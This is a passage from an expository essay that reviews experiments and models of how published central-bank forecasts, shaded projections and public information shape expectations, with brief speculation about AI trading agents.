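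In *Central Bank Communication That Works*, Kryvtsov and Petersen (2019) later tested simpler messages on 224 students in groups of seven. Over 70 periods, each student forecast one firm's price, one household's spending, and the interest rate. The central bank sometimes left the interest rate unchanged at random, so it had something to explain. Some groups received no announcements. In others, the central bank announced the direction of the last rate change, the likely direction of the next one, or the number of periods until the rate would change.

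The next table shows how far forecasts rose in total over the first two periods after a 100-basis-point demand shock. Smaller numbers mean the shock disturbed expectations less.

| Announcement | Price forecasts | Spending forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 104 | 97 |
| Direction of the last change | 71 | 24 |
| Likely direction of the next change | 86 | 58 |
| Periods until the next change | 88 | 63 |

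Announcing past changes worked best. With the other two announcements, the reductions in price forecasts were not statistically significant, and the reductions in spending forecasts were only weakly significant. Announcing past changes also halved the cumulative rise in inflation over the ten periods after the shock. Announcing the time until the next change had a similar effect on inflation but lowered output.

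Surprisingly, the announcement of past changes had an effect even though the students could already see every past interest rate on their screens. It did not noticeably improve their predictions of interest rates. Kryvtsov and Petersen argue that the message drew students' attention to monetary policy and gave them a reference point because it was simple and related to something they had just experienced. The effect came almost entirely from the less accurate forecasters. The response of their price forecasts fell by half and that of their spending forecasts nearly vanished, while the more accurate forecasters showed no significant change.

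These gains are smaller than they sound. The halving applies only to the response to a demand shock. The standard deviation of inflation as a whole fell from 196 to just 186 basis points, though it was 169 in the groups that heard about the likely next change. Kryvtsov and Petersen prefer the response to a known shock because the overall figure mixes the effects of different shocks and of the central bank's own reactions. Their measure isolates the effect of the announcement well, but a central bank that wants stable inflation also cares about the total. The experiment did not include an inflation projection, so it can't show whether a reminder about the past would work better than the rational projection.

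### One number or a range

Many central banks publish a range around their forecast to show how uncertain it is. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, tested whether publishing this range weakens the forecast's influence. They used nearly the same economy and the same kind of rational projection, but students forecast only inflation, one and two periods ahead. The students also stated how far off they expected each forecast to be, and earned more for a narrower margin, provided inflation fell within it.

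Some groups saw only a point forecast, a single number for each future period. Others saw the same numbers with a shaded band, which the instructions said would contain actual inflation about 66% of the time. There were six groups of seven in each treatment. For forecasts one period ahead, the averages were:

| Measure | No projection | Point forecast | Point forecast with range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
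| Forecasts that matched the projected number | 15% | 41% | 34% |
| Disagreement between students (basis points) | 32 | 17 | 21 |
| Average error (basis points) | 36 | 31 | 34 |
| Error that students expected (basis points) | 27 | 17 | 30 |

The point forecast alone anchored expectations better on every measure than the point forecast with a range. Adding the range made only a modest difference to how many students used the number and how accurate their forecasts were, but it had a larger and clearer effect on their confidence. The stability of inflation did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence about individual forecasts than about the economy.

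The students who saw the range judged their uncertainty fairly well, expecting to miss by 30 basis points and missing by 34 on average. Those who saw only the point forecast expected to miss by 17 and missed by 31. Rholes and Petersen describe all the students as highly overconfident because, they say, a rational student would have expected an error of 113 basis points. That number is the standard deviation of new demand shocks, and the model's equations pass only about a quarter of such a shock on to inflation if people forecast rationally. By that calculation, the figure should be about 28.

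When an authoritative forecaster hides its uncertainty, people's forecasts become closer together and slightly more accurate, but people also become much more confident than they should be. Overconfidence did little harm in the experiment because the students only made forecasts. A trading agent that underestimated its likely error by half might borrow too much or hold too little in reserve, and many agents could do so at once if they all relied on the same official forecast.

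Rholes and Petersen also ran a version in which each student was the only forecaster in an economy. The projection contained the same information, but the students had nobody to coordinate with. About 48% of them forecast much as the rational projection would suggest, compared with roughly 80% of students in groups. People therefore seem to value a projection largely because others use it, which in theory can also lead them to rely on it too much.

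Surveys suggest that ranges may do less harm outside the laboratory. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025), in *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, gave randomly chosen Canadian households inflation statistics with or without a measure of uncertainty. The statistics lowered households' inflation expectations and made them less uncertain about inflation, and adding the measure of uncertainty changed neither result. One reason for the difference from the laboratory may be that households answering a survey don't need to match each other's answers.

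The advantage of a single number may not last, either. *Anchors aweigh*, a 2026 Bank of England paper, also found that point forecasts anchored expectations slightly better at first. But it describes this advantage as fragile, because expectations moved sharply away from the forecasts after forecast errors, particularly large ones. A forecaster that publishes only a number may gain a little influence in calm periods and lose it in a large shock, when an anchor would be most useful.

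### What might carry over to AI agents

Laboratory forecasts of inflation resemble real ones. Cornand and Hubert (2020), in *On the external validity of experimental inflation forecasts*, compared them with forecasts from surveys, financial markets and central banks. Forecast errors from all four sources were large, tended to persist and were partly predictable from past information. The laboratory forecasts were closer to those from surveys and markets than to those of central banks.

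Despite this similarity, people outside the laboratory may respond to projections differently. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen cite a study of 23 countries in which Jain and Sutherland found that central banks' projections of inflation and output generally did not reduce errors or disagreement in private forecasts of those variables. Interest-rate projections helped with forecasts of interest rates but had no large or consistent effect on inflation expectations. Real forecasters have many other sources of information and may have seen the central bank's reasoning before it publishes a number.

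The four experiments are also not fully independent, since Petersen is an author of all of them and they use closely related models with participants in Canada. The harm from the adaptive projection is the most convincing result, because it appeared in both runs and follows from the equations. The evidence that the rational projection and the single number help comes from a few groups and shows smaller differences.

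Students may be a poor guide to how AI agents would behave. In Kryvtsov and Petersen's 2013 experiment, the students spent about 45% of their time looking at past outcomes and 0.3% reading the technical description of the economy. An AI agent can read the whole description before every forecast, so it might gain less from a simple reminder of the central bank's latest action. It might also work out the rational forecast without help, though it would still have to guess whether other agents would use it.

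AI agents may also disagree less than people. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) asked language models to play various experts and collected 118,400 economic forecasts, which covered a much narrower range than those of human experts. In the student economies, a minority could hold the median at the central bank's number because the others were often scattered on both sides of it. If the others all gave nearly the same answer, the median would move to them. For example, four copies of one model in a group of seven would set the median whatever the central bank published.

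The central banks in these experiments knew the economy's equations, all the parameter values and the size of each shock, which no real forecaster does. Even then, the adaptive projection did harm because of an assumption about people. A real forecaster can also be wrong about the economy, and the experiments can't show how long people would follow a projection based on the wrong model. They also didn't cover deliberately biased projections or a central bank unable to cut interest rates below zero.

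Nobody in these experiments had a reason to mislead anyone. The students could not see one another's forecasts, had nothing to trade and earned money only for accuracy. In a real market, an agent could profit by buying just before a forecast it expected others to follow, or by feeding false data to the forecaster.

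## How forecasters keep or lose credibility

In the experiments so far, the central banks published the forecasts their models produced. A forecaster might instead shade its forecast by publishing a higher or lower number than it expects, to steer people. Shading works only while people use the forecast, and it may give them a reason to stop using it.

Credibility here means how far agents use the published forecast as their own. It is different from the forecast's accuracy and from agents' belief in the forecaster's good faith. In the six-agent share market, an agent that suspected the regulator of lying would still do well to copy the forecast if the other five agents did.

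### A central bank that shades its projections

*The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections* (Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi, 2022) tested shading on 168 people in Berlin, nearly all students, divided into 24 economies of seven. After eight periods without projections, the most accurate forecaster in each economy took a separate role at the central bank, and the median forecast of the other six helped determine inflation. Twenty calm periods followed, then nine that began with a severe slump. Participants knew roughly how the economy worked and that the bank had an inflation target, but not that the target was 0.18% a year.

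In each period, a computer calculated an honest forecast and the median forecast that would bring inflation straight to the target. To find the honest forecast, it used the economy's exact equations and assumed that people switch between simple rules, such as following the trend or copying the projection, depending on which has worked best recently. It then tried many possible projections and picked the one closest to the inflation that would follow from publishing it, so the honest forecast was an approximate fixed point.

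Suppose the honest forecast is 2%, but inflation would reach the target if people expected 0.5%. A bank that publishes 2% has a shading score of 0, one that publishes 0.5% has a score of 1, and one that publishes 1.25% has a score of 0.5.

In six economies, the participant at the central bank chose the projection and earned money for either stable inflation or credibility, whichever the computer drew at the end. In another six, an algorithm chose it:

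- If inflation was within half a point of the target, the algorithm published the target.
- If inflation was higher, it weighted the two numbers by its recent credibility. In the example, it would publish 0.65% with a credibility of 0.9, but 1.7% with a credibility of 0.2.
- If inflation was lower, it averaged the target and the latest inflation rate. The target had a weight of 50% while inflation was falling and 80% while it was rising.

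Six more economies received random numbers between −5% and 5% during the calm periods and the algorithm's projections during the slump. The last six received no projections.

The credibility score in this experiment is 1 if a participant's forecast matches the projection exactly, 0.47 if it is half a point away and 0.05 if it is a full point away. Ahrens and colleagues report these averages for the calm periods, with the number of deflationary spirals in the slump in the last row:

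| Measure | No projection | Human | Algorithm | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shading score | – | 0.35 | 0.81 | – |
| Disagreement (spread of the middle half of forecasts, in points) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Inflation's squared distance from target | 1.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| Credibility score in the last calm period | – | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Economies with a deflationary spiral | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

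Shaded projections made inflation much steadier, whether a person (p = 0.026) or the algorithm (p = 0.009) chose them. The evidence that they reduced disagreement in calm periods is weaker. Neither reduction in the table is significant at the 5% level, although the effects were significant in a regression that controlled for recent swings in inflation. Random projections had no significant effect on inflation.

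Participants who saw shaded projections relied less on past inflation. The latest inflation rate measurably influenced 92% of participants who saw no projection, 47% of those who saw one chosen by a person, and 56% of those who saw one chosen by the algorithm. Human-chosen projections measurably influenced 69% of participants, with a median weight of 0.8, so a projection one point higher raised their forecasts by about 0.8 points. Random projections measurably influenced 31%, with a median weight of 0.2. The algorithm's projections also measurably influenced only 31%, with a median weight of 1.4, but it published the target so often that its projections varied little, which made their influence hard to measure.

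The credibility scores of nearly 0.9 probably overstate how many people copied the projection. When inflation hardly moves, someone who never reads the projection may still forecast close to it. A stricter test, like Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's, counts only forecasts within five basis points of the projection. Only about 17.5% of all forecasts, including those from the economies with random numbers, met that test.

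### Optimism when interest rates are at zero

In normal times, a central bank dampens pessimism by cutting interest rates. In the experiment's equations, inflation then falls by about 0.95 points for each point that the median forecast falls, if output expectations stay the same. Once the interest rate is zero, the bank can't cut it further, and inflation falls by 1.29 points instead. If expectations have fallen far enough, each outcome is worse than people expected, so they lower their forecasts again, and prices and output keep falling in a deflationary spiral. A projection that raises expectations also has more effect when the rate is zero, because the bank doesn't raise it in response.

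To force a slump, the experimenters reduced demand for four periods in a row. Half of the economies without a projection fell into a spiral, compared with two of the 18 that had shaded projections (p = 0.052). Economies without a projection spent a median of five periods at a zero interest rate, compared with a median of between 1.5 and 3 periods for those with one.

One of those two spirals occurred in an economy whose human forecaster published almost exactly the honest forecast, which predicted a spiral. The other five human forecasters shaded their projections upwards, with scores between 0.39 and 0.81, and avoided a spiral. This is a single case, and the forecasters chose how much to shade, so Ahrens and colleagues also simulated economies in which everyone adopts the projection. All six spiralled with the honest forecast, and none did with the algorithm's projections.

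The optimistic projections were not obviously false. The honest forecast assumed that people would mostly extrapolate from the recent past, much like the adaptive projection that did harm in Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's experiment. The economy also has two steady states, one near the target and one with interest rates stuck at zero, so more than one forecast might have come true, as in the newspaper's bank-run example. In the short run, though, the optimistic projections were wrong. Prices still fell in six or seven of the nine periods, and the algorithm's average credibility score dropped from about 0.9 to 0.5.

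### How a missed target loses its followers

An earlier experiment, *Stabilizing expectations at the zero lower bound* (Arifovic and Petersen, 2017), tested inflation targets that changed with the state of the economy. Announcing these targets, whether in numbers or in words, made crises neither shorter nor milder. Persistent government spending that participants could anticipate did make recessions less severe. But when the underlying economy recovered slowly enough, participants became so pessimistic that neither monetary nor fiscal policy worked. *History-Dependent Monetary Regimes* (Arifovic, Salle and Truong, 2023) describes the problem as a need to "see it to believe it", because people stopped using the targets once shocks had pushed inflation down far enough.

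Suppose a central bank wants prices to rise by 2% a year and promises to make up any shortfall. If inflation is zero for a year, the bank has to announce about 4% for the next year. If inflation is zero again, it has to announce about 6%. Each miss moves the announcement further from what people have just experienced. With interest rates already at zero, the bank can reach 4% only if people expect higher inflation, and anyone who expects it while the others don't will make a bad forecast. After a miss, the people who doubted the bank have the better forecasting record, so fewer people believe the next announcement. Missed targets could deepen pessimism in this way, although Arifovic and Petersen link the deepest pessimism to slow recovery and not specifically to missed targets.

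A promise that people believe can have a stronger effect than a forecast, but it can also do harm. In *Forward Guidance and the Role of Central Bank Credibility*, Goy, Hommes and Mavromatis (2018) simulated an economy of imperfectly rational households in which the central bank's credibility could rise and fall. Publishing forecasts and committing to a path of interest rates both made the economy more likely to escape from zero rates. The commitment seemed more powerful on its own, but it made the economy more volatile afterwards and left people worse off overall.

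In practice, people seem to believe announcements only partly. Cole and Martínez-García, in *The effect of central bank credibility on forward guidance*, estimated that the US Federal Reserve's announcements about future interest rates were fairly credible, but that output and inflation responded less favourably than they would have under full credibility.

### Explaining a rule and issuing a number

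Under price-level targeting, a central bank makes up for past shortfalls in inflation, while under ordinary inflation targeting it ignores past misses. In theory, price-level targeting is better in a slump because people who understand it expect higher inflation after a shortfall. Borrowing then looks cheaper, even if the bank can't cut interest rates.

Kostyshyna, Petersen and Yang (2022), in *A Horse Race of Monetary Policy Regimes*, compared six policies in online experiments with 252 students. The instructions explained each policy in words and equations, and the students' screens always showed the target. After a large fall in demand, all six economies with price-level targeting ended in deflationary spirals, while none of the six with inflation targeting did. Under price-level targeting, students moved both their inflation and output forecasts in the direction the rule implied just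 26% of the time. *History-dependent monetary policy* (2025), a revision of the study, attributes the failure to students' habit of extrapolating from the past and to the extra effort of converting a price level into an inflation rate.

The experimenters then ran six more economies in which the central bank published inflation and output projections for the next five periods. Five of the six stayed stable, and students moved both forecasts in the right direction 50% of the time. The bank also told students whether prices were above or below target and how it would respond, so the projections may not fully explain these results.

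Arifovic and colleagues isolated the effect of the number. They ran 18 economies with six participants each, an inflation target of 5% and two slumps, one caused by falling demand and the other by rising costs. Under price-level targeting, some groups knew only the rule. Others also saw the inflation rate that would return prices to their target path. If prices are 1% behind, for example, it takes inflation of about 6% to close the gap in one period. The table shows how far inflation was from 5% on average, in percentage points, from the start of each slump:

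| Policy | Falling demand | Rising costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation targeting | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| Price-level targeting, rule only | 6.54 | 9.51 |
| Price-level targeting with guidance | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The guidance turned price-level targeting from the worst policy for inflation into the best, and the difference between the two versions is highly significant after both shocks. But after the rise in costs, output with guidance was 2.8 points from normal on average, compared with 1.1 under inflation targeting.

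Arifovic and colleagues found that credibility fell sharply at the start of each slump, as it did for Ahrens and colleagues' algorithm, but then climbed back towards 1. They describe a loop in which the policy moves inflation towards the announced number, which gives people a reason to use the next one. In Arifovic and Petersen's earlier experiment, the announced targets did not regain credibility like this. Participants in the newer experiment could see a ranking of one another's forecasts, so they could copy someone who did well by following the guidance, which may have helped credibility recover.

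People who knew the rule apparently did not work out what it implied for the next period, and giving them a number meant they did not have to. But people given a number for one quantity must still infer the others. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* describes how professional forecasters reacted in 2011 and 2012, when the Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep interest rates low until certain dates. The forecasters agreed that rates would stay low for a long time, but some took this as a sign of a weak economy and others as a promise of more support.

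### The case for and against shading

In calm periods, a central bank can get much of the benefit without shading. In Ahrens and colleagues' simulations, inflation's squared distance from the target was 1.61 without a projection, 0.74 when everyone adopted the honest forecast, and 0.16 when everyone adopted the algorithm's shaded one. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from giving people an honest number to agree on. The case for shading is much stronger in a slump, when an honest forecast of a collapse may help cause it. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that fully truthful projections may do harm under severe stress.

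Their experiment did not test how people react when they learn that a forecaster shades its projections. Participants knew from the instructions that the central bank had extra information and, in the algorithm's case, that it might or might not use that information. They were not told how it shaded its projections. Participants were more likely to use a projection if the previous one had been accurate, so a forecaster that shades heavily could lose influence even if nobody suspects its motives.

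The loss could come suddenly because followers help to hide the shading. Suppose that inflation would be 1% if everyone forecast 1%, but the central bank publishes 2%. Inflation rises by 0.95 points for each point in the average forecast, and anyone who ignores the bank forecasts 1%:

| Share of people who adopt 2% | Inflation | Visible error of the projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.95% | 0.05 points |
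| Half | 1.48% | 0.52 points |
| None | 1.00% | 1.00 point |

If half of the followers leave for any reason, the visible error becomes about ten times as large, which gives the other half a reason to leave too. This is more likely to start in a slump, when the bank most needs its influence, because shocks produce large errors even in honest forecasts.

A forecaster may be able to regain lost credibility. In the economies with random numbers, the average score rose from near zero to 0.4 when the algorithm took over, even though participants' stated opinion of the projections' accuracy improved only slightly. Some of this rise may have been coincidence, since a plausible projection is closer to most people's forecasts than a random one. But people may also have started to use projections that they still didn't trust.

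### An audience that can check every past forecast

The participants in these experiments were people with limited time, who may have judged the central bank mainly by its latest errors. Software can compare every past forecast with its outcome in seconds. No experiment appears to have tested how such checking would affect a forecaster that shades its forecasts, so the rest of this section is inference.

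Occasional shading would be easier to detect. Suppose a central bank has published 100 forecasts with random errors of about one point, and the ten it made in slumps were too optimistic by one point on average. The average error over all 100 is only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Over the ten slump forecasts it is 1 point, more than three times what chance would typically produce. An AI agent that sorted the record by economic conditions would notice the difference, but it might also accuse honest forecasters, because searching many subsets of a record will turn up some apparent bias by chance.

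However, checking forecasts faster does not provide more evidence. Slumps are rare, so even a complete record may contain only a few relevant forecasts. Outcomes alone also cannot expose shading that nearly everyone follows, such as the shading that produced an error of only 0.05 points. If the bank published its model and data, an agent could overcome both limits by calculating the honest forecast itself and comparing it with the published one on the same day.

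AI agents would probably also discover a forecaster's bias less gradually than people do. People notice a bias at different times, so a forecaster that loses some followers can correct it before losing the rest. Many copies of one AI model could reach the same conclusion from the same record at once. If they all stopped following the forecast, it could go from nearly right to badly wrong in a single period. But agents that all detect the bias might still use the forecast because each expects the others to use it. The forecaster would then keep its influence after losing its reputation for honesty, until some agents expected the others to stop using the forecast.

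## Why agents can rely too much on a public forecast

Even an honest forecast can do harm if agents follow it partly because others do. Agents that want to be close to one another as well as to the truth give a published forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies, and its errors spread to all of them. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this problem, and economists have debated the model ever since.

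### A model with two sources of information

Suppose that nobody knows exactly what a share is worth. Each of many agents sees the same published forecast of the share's value and a private estimate that no other agent sees. Both are right on average, and their random errors are independent. The quality of each is measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let a be the precision of the published forecast and b the precision of each private estimate.

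Every agent then names a number. It loses points for the squared distance between its number and the true value, which has a weight of 1 − r, and for its distance from the other agents' numbers, which has a weight of r. The second part is a contest. An agent that is closer to the others than average gains what the rest lose, so the contest adds nothing to the group's total. Morris and Shin based it on Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The best number for an agent is

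(1 − r) × expected true value + r × expected average of the others' numbers

If agents cared only about the true value, the weight they gave the published forecast would be a / (a + b), and the rest would go to their private estimates. In equilibrium, where every agent does the best it can given what the others do, the weight is

a / (a + b(1 − r))

The two formulas give the same result when r is 0. As r rises, agents rely more on the published forecast, even though it is no more accurate.

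The share market from the earlier experiments has the same structure. Its rule for the current round's price, 20/21 × (3 + average forecast), equals 1/21 × 60 + 20/21 × average forecast, where 60 is the share's value. An agent paid to predict that price therefore behaves as if r were 20/21, or about 0.95, even though nobody rewards it for agreeing with the others. If the value were uncertain and a published forecast of it were as precise as each agent's own estimate, an agent would give the forecast a weight of 50% when estimating the value but about 95% when predicting the price.

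### How a weak forecast makes everyone less accurate

The table uses r = 0.75 and b = 8. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the agents' numbers and the true value. It is (a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))² in equilibrium and 1 / (a + b) with weights chosen only for accuracy.

| Precision of the forecast (a) | Weight for accuracy alone | Equilibrium weight | Error with accuracy weights | Error in equilibrium |
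| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast | – | – | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 20% | 0.118 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 11% | 33% | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 50% | 80% | 0.063 | 0.085 |

A forecast with a precision of 0.5 has a typical error four times as large as a private estimate's. It still contains some information, so agents would become slightly more accurate if they gave it a weight of 6%. In equilibrium they give it a weight of 20%, which raises their mean squared error from 0.125 without the forecast to 0.16. The forecast would have to be eight times as precise (a = 4) for agents to be as accurate as they were without it.

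Agents can rely too much on a public forecast even when they reason carefully. Suppose an agent's private estimate is 60 and the published forecast, which has a precision of 0.5, is 62. The agent's best guess of the true value is 60.12. It knows the other agents have also seen the forecast, so it expects their guesses to average 60.23, and their guesses about one another to average 60.33. Each further step brings the figure closer to 62, because the forecast is the only information the agent knows the others have. After weighing all these steps, the agent names 60.4.

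The agents would all do better if they agreed to give the forecast a weight of only 6%. But if the others kept to this, an agent could gain by raising its own weight to 10%, which would leave the others worse off. Once they had all done so, each could gain by raising its weight again, and so on up to 20%.

Relying too much on a public forecast can harm the accuracy of a market price more than that of any single agent. With many agents, the independent errors in their private estimates cancel out, so their average would be almost exactly right without a published forecast. An error in the published forecast does not cancel, because every agent shares it. A forecast with a precision of 8, the same as the private estimates, reduces each agent's mean squared error from 0.125 to 0.085 but raises that of their average from almost zero to 0.08. Morris and Shin call a similar example simplistic,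 since in practice private estimates often draw on the same sources and share some of their errors.

Overreliance on a public forecast depends on positive feedback, where agents do better by acting alike. Morris and Shin also considered agents who do better by acting differently from one another, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and found that they rely too much on private information instead.

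### How likely the harm is

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply with the same main title, argued that the model actually favours publishing. Making the forecast more precise reduces accuracy only if

a / b < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, one eighth, when r is 0.75. If r is one half or less, extra precision never does harm. Svensson considered it very unlikely that a central bank's information would be less than one eighth as precise as a single private agent's, since central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data. He also cited evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

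The one-eighth limit applies to small improvements in an existing forecast. In the table, the error stops rising at this limit, where a = 1. The limit is higher when the choice is between publishing a forecast and publishing nothing. Svensson calculated that a forecast makes agents less accurate than no forecast if a is below b(2r − 1), which is half of b when r is 0.75. A forecast as precise as a private estimate therefore always makes agents more accurate than no forecast. Svensson added that some public information always exists, so the comparison with none is hypothetical.

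In their reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that the precision a forecast needs can be high when r is close to 1. In the share market, where r is 20/21, a forecast has to be about 90% as precise as a private estimate to be better than no forecast. If the two are equally precise, publishing the forecast reduces the agents' mean squared error by only about 9%, whereas it would halve the error of agents who cared only about the share's value.

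They also dropped the assumption that errors are independent. In their example, two agents' private estimates share part of their error, as they might if both agents believed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. The central bank has two equally precise sources of its own, one affected by the conventional wisdom and one independent of it. If it publishes only the independent source, the agents' mean squared error is 0.347. If it publishes the average of both, the error rises to 0.389, even though the average is twice as precise. Both policies are better than publishing nothing, which leaves the error at 0.5. These figures assume that the conventional wisdom affects the bank's source twice as strongly as it affects the agents' estimates. If its effect on the bank's source is halved, to match its effect on the agents, publishing the average reduces the error to 0.2. Svensson thought equal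 effects were the more sensible benchmark.

Public information can be imprecise, whatever the quality of central banks' forecasts. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures out of concern that noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. A central bank's other powers may matter too. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly through its policy.

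Another objection is that the model gives no social value to agreement. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, confirmed that a wish to coordinate makes agents more sensitive to public information and the economy as a whole more volatile. Whether this is harmful depends on how useful coordination is to society, a point that Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, credit to Angeletos and Pavan. Cornand and Heinemann also describe a version of the model by Michael Woodford in which agreement counts as a benefit and more precise public information always helps. In the worked example, a forecast with a precision of 1 raises the mean squared error from 0.125 to 0.167 but reduces the average squared distance between two agents' numbers from 0.25 to 0.11. If society gives accuracy a weight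 of 0.25 and agreement a weight of 0.75, as the agents do, the total loss falls from 0.219 to 0.125.

Morris and Shin's standard seems right for traders who compete to guess one another's next move, because one trader's profit from guessing well is another's loss. Woodford's standard fits firms that set prices, because the economy may work better when similar goods have similar prices. A central bank could therefore be right to publish its inflation forecast but wrong to publish its view of share prices.

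### How strongly people react to public information

The model assumes that agents fully follow the chain of reasoning about one another. Cornand and Heinemann tested this on 288 people, mainly students, in Strasbourg. In each of about 50 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Each participant saw two equally accurate hints within 10 of the hidden number, one shared with the partner and one private. In most rounds, participants chose a number and lost points based on its squared distance from the hidden number, from the partner's choice, or from both.

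The next table compares the weights participants gave to the shared hint with the equilibrium weights. The observed weights are averages from the first and second halves of each part of the experiment. Cornand and Heinemann ran the parts in two different orders.

| Weight on matching the partner (r) | Equilibrium weight on the shared hint | Observed weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 48–49% |
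| 0.25 | 57% | 51–52% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 52–59% |
| 1 | 100% | 67–82% |

People relied more on the shared hint when matching mattered more, but less than the theory predicts. With r at 0.25 or 0.5, their choices did not move towards the equilibrium as they gained experience. Even when the hidden number no longer affected their pay, most groups gave some weight to their private hints, which made it harder to match.

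Cornand and Heinemann's main explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. Someone who ignores the partner gives each hint a weight of 50%. Someone who expects the partner to do that gives the shared hint 62.5% when r is 0.5, and a third step raises its weight to about 66%. The groups' averages mostly lay between the first and second steps. Participants also underestimated how much they could infer from the shared hint about their partners' beliefs, but this mistake was too small to explain the whole gap.

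Limited reasoning protects people from a weak public forecast. Cornand and Heinemann show that if agents stop at the second step, a more precise forecast never makes them less accurate in Morris and Shin's model. The margin can be narrow, however. In the worked example, with a forecast precision of 0.5, these are the mean squared errors:

| Agents' reasoning | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| No forecast | 0.125 |
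| One step | 0.118 |
| Two steps | 0.121 |
| Three steps | 0.128 |
| Equilibrium | 0.160 |

A single extra step of reasoning is enough to turn a helpful forecast into a harmful one.

*Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports a later experiment in which participants chose which information to pay attention to. Here too, participants reacted less strongly to public announcements than theory predicts, which Baeriswyl and colleagues attribute partly to limited reasoning and partly to inattention. People may still overreact to poor information for other reasons. In a laboratory market run by Ackert, Church and Gillette, where no one had private information, traders overreacted to unreliable public signals and underreacted to reliable ones.

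### When a public forecast replaces private research

So far, agents have received their private estimates for free. In practice research costs money, and a good public forecast makes it less worthwhile. *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) uses a model of a financial market to show that when a central bank is more open, traders can buy so much less information that the market gets worse at predicting the bank's decisions. This can happen even if the bank knows more than any single trader, so Svensson's defence does not apply.

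Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, tested the idea in six laboratory sessions with 16 to 20 traders each, almost all of them students at Utrecht University. They traded an asset for 25 rounds. Its payout averaged 200 points, with a standard deviation of 70. Before trading, everyone received a free public signal about the payout, and each trader could pay 120 points for a private signal with a standard deviation of 40. That price was 1% of the expected value of a trader's initial asset holding. The standard deviation of the public signal varied from round to round, between 90 (nearly useless) and 1 (almost perfect).

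| Standard deviation of the public signal | Traders who bought private information (median) | Average error of public information | Average error of the market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 69.4% | 44.1 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 52.5% | 22.0 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 19.4% | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 19.9% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 0.8 | 9.7 |

When the free public signal was poor, most traders bought private information, and the market price predicted the payout better than the signal did. When the signal improved, with its standard deviation falling from 30 to 10, the share of traders buying private information fell by almost two thirds and the price became less accurate. The price was now a worse guide to the payout than the public signal, partly because the experimenters also varied the asset's supply at random, which moved prices for reasons unrelated to the payout.

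The fall in research is clear, but the evidence that it made prices less accurate is weaker. The rise in the price error from 15.7 to 19.1 is not statistically significant across all six sessions (p = 0.54). Excluding the first session makes it significant (p = 0.03), but that was the only session in which the error did not rise. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz point out that the first session had the least experienced traders, and that the rise was largest in the three sessions with the most experienced traders. In those three sessions, the rise was significant by one measure of the price but not by another. Even so, a free signal that was three times as accurate did not improve the market's predictions.

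### Prices that repeat the forecast

A forecaster also learns less from agents' expectations when they rely on it heavily. Central banks watch market prices because they reflect what many people know about the economy. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, argue that a bank cannot shape expectations and also learn much from them. They take issue with a speech in which Ben Bernanke said that clear communication makes markets more efficient and brings their expectations closer to the central bank's. They reply that the more communication aligns expectations with the bank's, the more doubtful it becomes that it makes markets more efficient. Morris, Shin and Tong write that a bank that manages beliefs very effectively will see "merely its own reflection" in the market.

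Suppose the true value of the share rises by 10. The agents' private estimates also rise by 10 on average, but the regulator doesn't notice the change. If agents give the regulator's old forecast a weight of 50%, the price rises by about 5, and the regulator has a clear sign that its forecast is out of date. If they give it the equilibrium weight of 95%, the price rises by less than 1, and random events that typically move the price by 2 would hide the change.

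Morris and Shin's evidence for this effect is indirect. In surveys collected by other economists, long-term inflation expectations had stopped responding to actual inflation in five countries with inflation targets, including Britain and Canada, but still responded in the United States and the euro area. Economists usually regard these anchored expectations as a success. Morris and Shin add that they reveal little about changes in the underlying economy. But expectations could also stop responding because people correctly believe that the central bank will bring inflation back to its target, in which case little information has been lost.

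There is better evidence that markets react to what the central bank watches. In October 1979, the Federal Reserve began to emphasise growth in the money supply, for which it already published weekly figures. In the hour and a half around each release, the variance of changes in a short-term interest rate was more than thirty times as high over the next three years as over the previous two. The figures had become important to traders largely because everyone knew that the Federal Reserve, and therefore other traders, would react to them.

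The loss matters less if the forecaster knows much more than the market. An all-knowing central bank would have nothing to learn from prices, as Morris and Shin acknowledge. The loss matters most for a forecaster that depends on prices, such as a public AI model that uses recent market data to update its forecasts. If agents follow the model closely, that data partly reflects the model's own previous forecast.

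### Whether AI agents fit the model

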